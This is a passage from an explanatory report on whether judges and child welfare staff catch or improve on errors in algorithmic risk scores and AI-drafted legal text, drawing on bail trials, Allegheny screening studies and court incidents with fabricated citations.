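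The city's procedure suits this kind of study unusually well. Judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. The researchers obtained the reports, so they could see most of what the judges had seen, including facts that the tool didn't use. The law also allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the mixed aims that complicate the Virginia data should matter less here.

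About 60 judges rotated through a court that sat day and night, and defendants on a given shift were assigned to judges nearly at random. This lets an evaluator estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. In a hypothetical example, some judges release 80 percent of defendants, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 90 percent, and the misconduct rate is 13 percent. Because the two groups of defendants are alike, extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 14 percent if judges released everyone.

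Angelova and colleagues drew such a line for all defendants, then drew another for defendants below each of a series of risk-score cutoffs. At low scores, the line barely has to extend beyond the data because some judges released everyone. They used these lines to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if each judge had released the same share of defendants but followed the tool in choosing whom to release.

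| Who goes free | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| The people judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Everyone the tool recommended releasing | About 84% | 13.8% (estimate) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimate) |

The first two rows have almost the same release rate, so comparing them roughly shows the main result. In the full judge-by-judge comparison, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Following the tool's ranking at the same release rates would have prevented an estimated 300 offences a year, including missed court dates.

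An estimated 90 percent of judges, with a margin of error of about 12 points, did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. A machine learning model would have done slightly better than the city's points table, and an estimated 95 percent of judges did worse than that model.

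### How far the estimates can be trusted

The study's estimate relies mainly on how judges were assigned. Without that assignment, an evaluator would have to allow for every detained person committing misconduct if released, or for none doing so. Angelova and colleagues report that the share of judges who did worse than the tool could then be anything from 0 to 98 percent. A more cautious version of their method extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. It still gave an estimate of at least 87 percent of judges doing worse than the tool.

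The comparison with chance is much less certain. A judge who released people at random would have a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent at any release rate, because a random group resembles the whole population. The judges' actual rate was higher, at 15.9 percent, which implies that the people they detained were safer on average than the people they released. For every 100 defendants, judges released 83, about 13.2 of whom committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would have produced about 14.7 cases, so the 17 they detained would have added only 1.5, a rate of about 9 percent.

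But the 14.7 percent estimate could be off by about two points either way. Within that margin, the misconduct rate among the 17 could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent, and at 20 percent the judges would have done better than chance on average. The margin of error on the "nearly 70 percent" figure is also wide, at about 28 points. The evidence that most judges did worse than the tool is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

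Money bail also complicates the result. The study counted a defendant as released if he got out of jail and detained if he didn't, whatever the judge had intended. If a judge set a modest sum for a low-risk man, expecting him to pay, and he couldn't, the study counted that as a decision to detain him. The written reports contained nothing about defendants' finances. Some of what looks like poor prediction of crime may therefore be poor prediction of who could pay. That would still be a fault in the decision, but a better risk score wouldn't fix it.

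### What separated the better judges

Some judges could outperform the tool by luck alone, so the researchers checked whether good results lasted. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the earlier half did about 0.7 points worse in the later half, which suggests that much of the difference was not due to luck.

The researchers then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. They put judges in the weaker group only if the estimated chance that they were worse than the tool was 90 percent or more, so even a judge with an 80 percent chance counted as stronger. Compared with the tool, the stronger group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points, and the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

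The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, so an override rate would not have identified them. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor didn't identify them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only one of eight characteristics to reach statistical significance, and only barely, so a court shouldn't use it to choose judges.

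The stronger and weaker judges treated the facts used in the score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from those facts, then used the predictions as the decisions. The two models had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the tool's. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from how judges used information that the tool lacked.

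The written reports give some idea of what that information was:

- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well.
- They were readier to release people accused of violence against an adult, or whose report listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community. Those facts did predict misconduct.
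- They set money bail more often, by about 10 points for defendants with the same score.
- The stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

The last difference means that a judge could get better results without being better at predicting who is dangerous, if the supervision or treatment she orders prevents some misconduct. The study measures this as accuracy in choosing whom to release, though she may instead have chosen the conditions of release well. The benefit to the public is the same, but a court that wanted to copy her success would then need to fund supervision rather than train judges to read files.

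Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what mattered when they set money bail. The stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographics, particularly race. With so few judges, these differences are only suggestive, but the answers fit the pattern in the court records.

### After a shocking case

The judges who became harsher after a released defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime were also in this city. A hearing for someone accused of homicide or another very serious violent crime triggered the change, and usually a different judge had released that person.

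Release rates fell by 5.4 points over the judge's next four shifts, then returned to normal. Angelova and colleagues found a drop of 5.6 points among the weaker judges and none among the stronger ones. The drop mainly affected people whom the tool recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

If judges had learned something useful from the shock, misconduct should have fallen among the people they still released. The estimated rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the margin of error was about five points either way, so this check is weak. The judges' quick return to normal is better evidence that they hadn't learned anything useful, because a judge who had learned something about risk would have no reason to forget it within days.

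The researchers think that a vivid case makes violence easier to imagine. Judges may also fear being blamed for the next such case. A later paper by the same team, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), offers some support for this. It studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny raised the agreement rate without making decisions noticeably more accurate.

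### One judge in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic judges always had the tool's advice, so we can't tell from that study whether they would have done better or worse without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, makes that comparison possible. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. In about half, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation, and in the rest the same judge decided without them. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return.

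The trial's counts, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, an earlier version of the paper, set out in full, show how the judge responded:

| | Judge didn't see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a signature bond when the tool recommended one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
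| Overall agreement | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail as a share of all cases | 25% | 26% |

According to these counts, the 70 percent agreement that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report for cases with the tool was the rate without it. The rate with the tool was nearly six points higher, so the override rate was about 24 percent rather than 30. Most overrides were lenient: 162 were signature bonds and 70 were cash bail. The advice moved decisions in both directions, so the total amount of cash bail hardly changed.

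Randomisation makes it possible to measure a change in accuracy without knowing what would have happened to the people who had to post cash. In an invented example, each group has 100 defendants, and the judge gives 75 of them a signature bond. Without the tool, 18 of the 75 are rearrested and 57 are not. With the tool, 16 are rearrested and 59 are not. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have avoided rearrest on a signature bond, but random assignment makes that number, *N*, about the same in both. The judge therefore sets needless cash bail for *N* − 57 people without the tool and *N* − 59 with it. Whatever *N* is, the judge who has the tool sets needless bail for two fewer people and gives signature bonds to two fewer people who are then rearrested.

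In the real trial, seeing the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to needless bail, mistaken signature bonds or the two combined, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues also found no benefit, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

The advice raised agreement by only about six decisions in every 100. Even if each of those changes had corrected a mistake, accuracy would have risen by at most about six points, unless other decisions had changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the count. The published results are provisional. They cover about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

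### The tool and a language model without the judge

The tool alone never set bail for any defendant in Dane County, so researchers have to estimate how accurate it would be as a binding rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed, rather than extrapolating. The range is fairly narrow because the only missing outcomes that matter are those of defendants who got cash bail, and the judge set it in a quarter of cases.

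Even at its best within that range, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, without making significantly fewer mistaken releases. In the counts above, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, and the judge set it for about 25 percent. Only about a quarter of all defendants were arrested again, so much of the extra bail would have been set for people who didn't need it.

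Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on *c*, the harm one assigns to a needless cash bail divided by the harm one assigns to a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did better than the tool if *c* is at least 1.78. The threshold was 1.63 when they considered missed court dates instead of new arrests, and 0.35 for violent arrests. Below these thresholds, the data are insufficient to tell which was better. The researchers could not conclude that the tool was better at any value of *c* from 0.01 to 100.

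For new arrests of any kind, we can conclude that the judge did better only if we consider needless bail nearly twice as bad as a new arrest. If we consider them equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive. The judge's advantage is much clearer for violent arrests. These occur in only about 5 percent of cases, so a rule that sets cash bail for 36 percent of people to prevent them will mostly set it needlessly.

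The researchers also tried Llama 3, a free language model from Meta. They gave it the same facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked for a yes-or-no answer on cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge. It recommended needless bail more often in every group of defendants and did not significantly reduce mistaken releases. The test used one prompt and a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would do. It does show that a court shouldn't assume a general-purpose model will be as lenient as a judge.

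Finally, they looked for cases in which the advice might help. The best simple rule was to show the judge the advice only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, which would have reduced the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

### Why the two studies point different ways

The two studies seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. The trial's main finding is that the judge did no better with advice than without it, while the mid-Atlantic study found that judges with advice did worse than the advice alone. Both can be true in the same court if a judge mostly keeps to her own view and the tool is more accurate than she is. The findings conflict only on whether the tool would do better than the judge if nobody could override it.

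| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Tool | Built locally and updated on local cases | Public Safety Assessment, a national tool, with a county framework |
| Decision | Whether the defendant got out of jail | Cash bail or a signature bond |
| What the judge knew | Mostly a written report | A hearing, where the prosecutor sometimes added facts |
| Release rate in the comparison | The same for judge and tool | The tool was harsher than the judge |
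| Missing outcomes | Estimated by extending a line | Best and worst cases |

The results could conflict just because the Dane County trial covered only one judge. If about one judge in ten beats the tool, this judge may be one of them. The trial can't show whether another judge in the same courthouse would have done as well. The hearing may also have given this judge more useful private information than the mid-Atlantic judges got from a report and a short video call.

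The release rates matter at least as much. When the tool and the judge release the same number of people, they can be compared without deciding how bad needless detention is. If each releases 70 people and four fewer of the tool's 70 commit misconduct, the tool has avoided four mistaken releases. It has also avoided four needless detentions, because it released four more people who don't commit misconduct. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for about 11 more people in every 100 than the judge did, so it was too harsh more often and possibly too lenient less often. It may have done poorly because the county's cutoff was strict, not because it ranked defendants badly. With a cutoff that set cash bail for 25 percent of people, the same scores might have done as well as the judge or better, but the published comparison doesn't test this.

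The two studies also measured different decisions, as the two Kentucky studies did. One looked at the type of bail, and the other at whether the defendant got out. In Dane County, some people with signature bonds still stayed in jail because another authority had asked the jail to hold them.

### What each study takes for granted

Angelova and colleagues' estimate relies on a trend line. If the few defendants whom almost every judge detained were far more dangerous than the trend suggests, the tool's true misconduct rate would be higher than the estimate, though mostly at high release rates, where the tool would release such people too. They also assume that judges wanted only to prevent misconduct, the one goal the law allowed. They checked this by repeating the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74 percent of judges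 did worse than the tool, so favouring one of these groups can't explain most of the result.

The trial doesn't need either assumption, because the cases in which the judge saw the tool were chosen at random. It does assume that seeing the scores in one case doesn't affect her decisions in others. A judge who sees the scores in half of her cases may learn to guess them in the rest, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the tool's effect. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce such problems, and an earlier analysis found no sign of them, but a trial with one judge can't rule out gradual learning.

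Its definition of a correct decision is also narrow. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have committed a new offence if released on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have prevented it. If a man pays $500 bail and commits the same burglary he would have committed on a signature bond, the judge's decision still counts as correct.

### What would settle the question

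A decisive study would combine the two designs. Several counties would randomly assign cases to many judges and randomly determine whether each judge saw the recommendation. The evaluator would record separately the type of bail set and whether the defendant was released, and would compare the tool with each judge at that judge's release rate. Before looking at the results, the counties would state how many needless detentions they would accept to prevent one new offence.

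The study would have to be large. If the tool's advice reduced misconduct among released defendants by the full 2.4 percentage points, from about 16 percent, an evaluator would need roughly 3,500 released defendants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. That is several times as many as in the published Dane County data. If judges often rejected the advice, its effect would be smaller, and the evaluator would need an even larger trial to detect it.

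Even then, nobody would know what the detained people would have done if released. The most direct remedy is for the court to release, under supervision, a random sample of the defendants whom the tool would release but the judge wants to detain. The judge would first record her decision and reasons as usual. In the example of 100 defendants, this would show how some of the 15 people on whom the whole comparison depends behave. If 100 such releases led to 15 cases of misconduct, the judges' harsh overrides were mostly needless, whereas 50 cases would mean the judges had seen something the tool missed.

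Courts would have good reason to hesitate before releasing people by lottery, since a judge had thought each of them too risky to release. They could exclude violent charges and begin with the lowest risk scores, where the tool's predictions are most certain and a harsh override most needs explaining. The results would then apply only to those cases. A county that refused to hold a lottery could still compare its strict and lenient judges if it assigned cases at random and kept a copy of what each judge had read.

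## Checking whether staff catch the algorithm's errors: child welfare screening

Researchers who study bail have to estimate which of a tool's recommendations were mistaken. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the errors could be identified more directly. A software fault caused child welfare staff to see some wrong scores for about a year and a half. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been, so they could check whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

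### A call, a score and a supervisor

When someone phones Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, a call worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family in county databases and recommends whether to investigate. The worker also runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of facts from those databases into a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of alleged physical or sexual abuse. It lets the county investigate or dismiss less specific reports of risk (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), and the score matters only for these reports.

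The first version of the tool, used from August 2016 to November 2018, gave each child one score for the chance of another report within two years and a second score for the chance of placement in foster care. Staff saw only the highest score of any child in the report. If a child's placement score reached 18, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation. A score of 20 for the chance of another report did not trigger this label. The recommendation was in fact presumptive, because a supervisor, though no one else, could dismiss the report by giving written reasons.

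The second version predicts only placement. It also adds a matching default for the lowest-risk cases, which staff dismiss unless a supervisor overrides the default. The county still uses the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". That is broader than the outcome the department gave in 2024, which was a judge removing the child from home.

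### A fault that showed staff the wrong scores

The errors occurred because database queries sometimes returned zero where a record existed, so the score could miss part of a family's history that staff could still read in the files. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen. They studied 11,802 reports from the 19 months before the tool's launch and the 17 months after it, excluding cases where staff had no choice.

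Staff who make good decisions despite a wrong score may have caught the error, or they may ignore all scores. Telling these apart takes three comparisons. Suppose 100 families in each column have equally serious histories:

| Investigations per 100 families | No tool | Correct high score | Wrongly low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore the score | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Staff follow the score | 60 | 80 | 40 |
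| Staff use the score but catch errors | 60 | 80 | 60 to 80 |

Before the tool existed, staff in Allegheny County investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label. After the launch they investigated 71 percent, and the rate was about the same however low the displayed score was. This held even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low, which fits the last row of the table.

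The evidence also fits another explanation. Staff may have learned from the tool's introduction to take family history more seriously in every case, and then paid little attention to individual scores. They would then have avoided the tool's errors without noticing them. So the evidence that wrongly low scores did little damage is stronger than the evidence that staff recognised them as wrong.

Staff showed the same resistance to scores in the middle of the range. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group, compared with 15 percent in the second.

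Staff were much worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the top band, they investigated families with scores that were too high about as often as families who had the same score correctly. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, so we can't tell from the 57 percent how many investigations the false label caused. Staff may have missed more of the high scores because an alarming record stands out when the score is low, but nothing in the file draws attention to a score that is too high.

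Most of the errors were small, so the study is a mild test of whether staff catch them. It also judges staff decisions against the recalculated score. Staff who agreed with that score may have been right about the child, or they may have shared the tool's mistakes. The figures on opened cases help a little in telling which, but they come from investigators in the same agency and cover only the families the agency chose to visit.

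### Racial gaps with and without staff

A correctly calculated score can still be unfair. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what staff did with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. After the researchers had written the paper, the county told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and they repeated the work with those in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The title of that follow-up promises more of the same, but some of the results changed:

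| | Original data | County's updated data |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone: Black and white children investigated | 71% and 51% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the rule alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

In the updated data, the racial gap was 17.9 percentage points under the rule, 7.1 points under staff who used the tool, and 7.8 points under staff before the tool was introduced. Staff avoided the rule's larger gap, but the tool did little to narrow the gap that already existed in their decisions.

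Part of the difference could come from the cutoff, since following the rule would have meant investigating about 59 percent of these children, and staff investigated about 47 percent. But a stricter cutoff that used only the mandatory label would still leave a gap of nearly 12 points, since that label covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children.

Staff departed from the rule in both directions for both racial groups, so they were not simply correcting for race. One supervisor called the smaller gap between the groups "not the intention, just the outcome". Some call workers did allow for bias in the reports, such as when a caller mistakes a cultural difference for abuse.

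A smaller gap doesn't prove that staff made better decisions, because children in the two groups may face different levels of danger. The accuracy figures can't show whether they did either, because they count an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the family again, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care. After the comparison reversed in the new data, Stapleton and colleagues stopped drawing a conclusion about whether staff or the tool was more accurate.

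### What staff know, and when they give in

What staff learn from calls helps them recognize when a score is misleading. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. In one case, the score seemed high because it included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting and whom the tool could not include. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score.

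Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked. The county had told them little because it feared they would adjust entries to get the score they wanted, as a few pretrial officers did in Virginia. So they experimented, betting on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, they thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, but additional children lower it.

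Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew what rate was acceptable, but a supervisor said that "someone's watching". Some staff admitted sometimes going along with a score against their own judgment. Each override required a written explanation, which staff found tedious. When they used that space to point out a possible fault in the tool, the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

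If the same fault happened today, staff might catch less of it. The faulty scores appeared in the tool's first 17 months, when many of the staff had learned the job without it. By the time of the interviews, four of the nine call workers had never worked without it, and staff believed they disagreed with it less than they once had. The published override rates are not comparable enough to test this. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff dismissed 34 percent of reports with the mandatory label. Cheng and colleagues give 21 percent for a slightly longer period, but they count children instead of reports and use different data.

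### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills measured whether children were better off, which none of the Allegheny studies did, in the trial discussed earlier for its effect on workers' attention. The February 2026 version of their paper covers 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool, led the design of Allegheny's, and helps to lead the research programme that the trial belongs to.

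Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree unanimously on what to do. They could see a score for a random half of households. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and represented the chance of foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history, used nothing from the new allegation, and came with no recommendation. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

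The score did not lead teams to investigate more families, or to investigate high-scoring children more often. But hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, with slightly stronger evidence (p = 0.046). An evaluator who checked only whether decisions tracked the score would have missed both improvements and concluded that the tool had no effect.

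The most likely reason is that teams chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6 percent when it had not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

The evidence for the researchers' other claims about the trial is weaker. Racial gaps in investigation seemed to shrink, but the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some comparison groups. In an earlier draft, the researchers reported a highly significant narrowing of health disparities, which they later traced to a software error. The tool never made decisions alone in the trial, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. They conclude that staff with the tool probably did better, but the staff's results were statistically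 indistinguishable from the best-case estimate for the tool alone.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second trial, which randomised supervisors' access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So staff can also help children by bringing their decisions closer to the score, although children in foster care may be reported less often simply because they are away from home.

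The Colorado county opened its tool to all reports after the trial, and other agencies have since adopted similar ones. The federal Administration for Children and Families encourages this in its brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026).

### Why discretion looks better here than in bail

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. The mid-Atlantic bail study compared judges with the tool by what defendants did after release. The study of Allegheny's faulty scores measured whether staff agreed with a corrected score, which a judge could do while predicting no better than the tool. The fairest comparison is between the trials in Colorado and Dane County, since both randomised access to algorithmic advice. Colorado's children did better when staff had the advice, while the decisions of the one judge in Dane County's trial did not detectably improve.

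The best explanation for Colorado's result is probably that staff knew what callers had said, which the score didn't include. The gains came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the team's notes mentioned uncertainty. But extra information isn't enough by itself, since most of the mid-Atlantic judges also had facts that the score left out, and they used them badly. Colorado's staff knew exactly what was missing because their training stressed that the score covered history and not the new allegation. Allegheny's staff had to guess what was missing, which makes their record harder to explain this way.

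Teamwork may help staff catch the algorithm's errors, but researchers have barely tested this. In Colorado, larger teams did not achieve clearly better results for children, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. In Allegheny, colleagues discussed difficult cases across their cubicles, but one supervisor still made the decision.

There is little sign that feedback helped. Investigators sometimes complained to Allegheny's supervisors about needless visits, but staff rarely got a useful answer about the tool. In Colorado, the benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, which suggests that teams learned little over that time, though the estimates are imprecise.

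The kind of fault mattered in Allegheny because staff could look up the records that the score had missed. If the developers had instead given a factor the wrong weight, the records would have matched the data used for the score, and nothing in the file would have looked wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that people can make up for missing data, but it provides little evidence about whether they can detect a badly built model.

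### Planting errors on purpose

An agency can test whether staff catch errors without waiting for a real fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to show staff wrong scores at random in real cases, but an evaluator could do it with closed ones. Staff would read the original call notes and files, see a score that was correct, too high, too low or missing, and say whether they would investigate. Some errors should come from a dropped record and others from a wrong weight. Scores that are too high need as much attention as the others, since those are the ones Allegheny's staff mostly missed.

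Suppose staff would investigate 60 percent of families whose score is correct and 45 percent of families whose score is too low. The evaluator would need about 170 decisions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few people make most of the decisions. The evaluator should also ask staff why they departed from a score, to distinguish those who noticed the missing record from those who never looked at the score. Staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do on a busy shift, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

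## Reviewing advice and drafts from language models

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, gives officials text instead of a score, such as a summary of the evidence, a legal memo, a proposed criminal sentence or a complete draft ruling. Judges in several countries now use such text, and the tests used for scores must be adapted before they work on it.

Evaluators can calculate an agreement rate only when there is a fixed recommendation, and a model's summary may not contain one. The summary can still affect the decision. If it leaves out the defendant's best argument, a judge may agree with every sentence in it and rule the wrong way. A model's advice can also change from one use to the next. Carissa Chen tested 16 commercial models on 100 questions about historical legal interpretation, using more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*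 reports her conclusion that a model may answer the same question differently a few months later. An evaluator who reruns a judge's prompt may therefore get a different answer from the one the judge saw.

A draft ruling also comes with its reasons already written. A judge who has to write the reasons may find that a decision doesn't hold up, but a model can produce fluent reasons for either side. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026), the lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. This worry predates AI, since law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges.

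### An AI clerk in two California courts

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI assistant called Learned Hand in February 2026. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. In Riverside County, seven attorneys use it, mostly for research memos, and the court says the tool does not draft tentative rulings there. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, says judges can check its statements against the sources and that court systems in 10 states use it (KFI AM 640, *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, 2026).

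A Los Angeles spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract also allows live cases. Testing on decided motions is safer, but it can't show whether a draft would have changed the ruling. The court says it holds the tool to the standards it sets for law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Those standards cover the quality of the draft, but a court also needs to know how its judges respond to a bad one. The company has not published its own accuracy results.

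People outside the court may never find out that a judge used the tool. Both courts' policies require disclosure only if AI wrote a document entirely, so a judge who changes one paragraph of a draft need not disclose that AI wrote the rest. Readers may not be able to tell from the final text either, because the software can use samples of a judge's writing style, according to *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

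The Los Angeles contract allows later use of the tool on two kinds of criminal motion, requests to exclude evidence and challenges by people already convicted. One judge feared that courts would take the tool's draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Psychologists call this anchoring, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several studies of it in legal decisions. No published study has tested whether Learned Hand's drafts have this effect.

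### Two federal orders with invented material

In July 2025, a federal court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Judge Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrators that his chambers had put an early draft on the docket without the usual review, which includes software for checking citations. The state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order, and he replaced it three days later.

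In New Jersey, Judge Neals wrote in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on a June 2025 securities decision, against his chambers' policy. A lawyer for the defendants found that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cited cases and attributed many quotations to decisions that did not contain them, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The lawyer did not ask Neals to reconsider his ruling, so an evaluator should count errors in the text separately from errors in the outcome.

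These cases show that AI errors can get through a court's ordinary procedures, but they are weaker evidence of automation bias. Wingate attributed the failure to a skipped review, so his case doesn't show what happens when a judge reads a false passage carefully. Opposing lawyers also had a reason to look for false quotations, but they would have had more trouble finding out that a model had steered the court away from a good argument.

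According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Judge Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI and added several levels of review. Judge Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, with every cited case printed and attached. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that in October 2026 an appeals court threw out an injunction Wingate had issued in the Mississippi case and ordered the case reassigned.

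### What courts tell judges to check

Shortly after both orders, the federal courts issued interim guidance that recommends users independently verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating decisions to AI, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). These are suggestions, and the office's summary for the Senate doesn't explain how to verify a draft. New York requires training and tells users to review AI text for unfair bias and stereotypes, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. California requires its courts to adopt policies that address false output, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes.

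Wingate's rule is more specific than any of these, and an evaluator can check compliance by looking for the printed cases in the file. Printing the cases exposes invented citations, but the reviewer still has to read the cases to catch misstated outcomes.

Such errors have been common. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17 to 33 percent of queries. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best model from mid-2024. Newer models may do better. These figures cover only the software's output and don't show how often judges let such errors through.

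### How many judges use it

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports a survey of US federal judges. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 112 responded, according to PYMNTS. One in three respondents permitted AI use in chambers, and one in four had no official policy. More than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). If none of the judges who didn't respond had ever used AI, the share of the full sample would be about 13 percent. The 60 percent figure also includes any judge who tried an AI tool once and then stopped.

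Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, told Minnesota Lawyer that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. The draft is less likely to influence his decision than if he read it first, but he could still miss a weakness that he would have noticed while writing the ruling himself.

Other judges find that checking uses up the time they hoped to save. Researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in late 2025 for *Judicial use of generative AI*, a report from the National Center for State Courts and a partner. Many said that a tool had given them a fictitious case or misdescribed a real one, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

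### Sentencing suggestions in China and Malaysia

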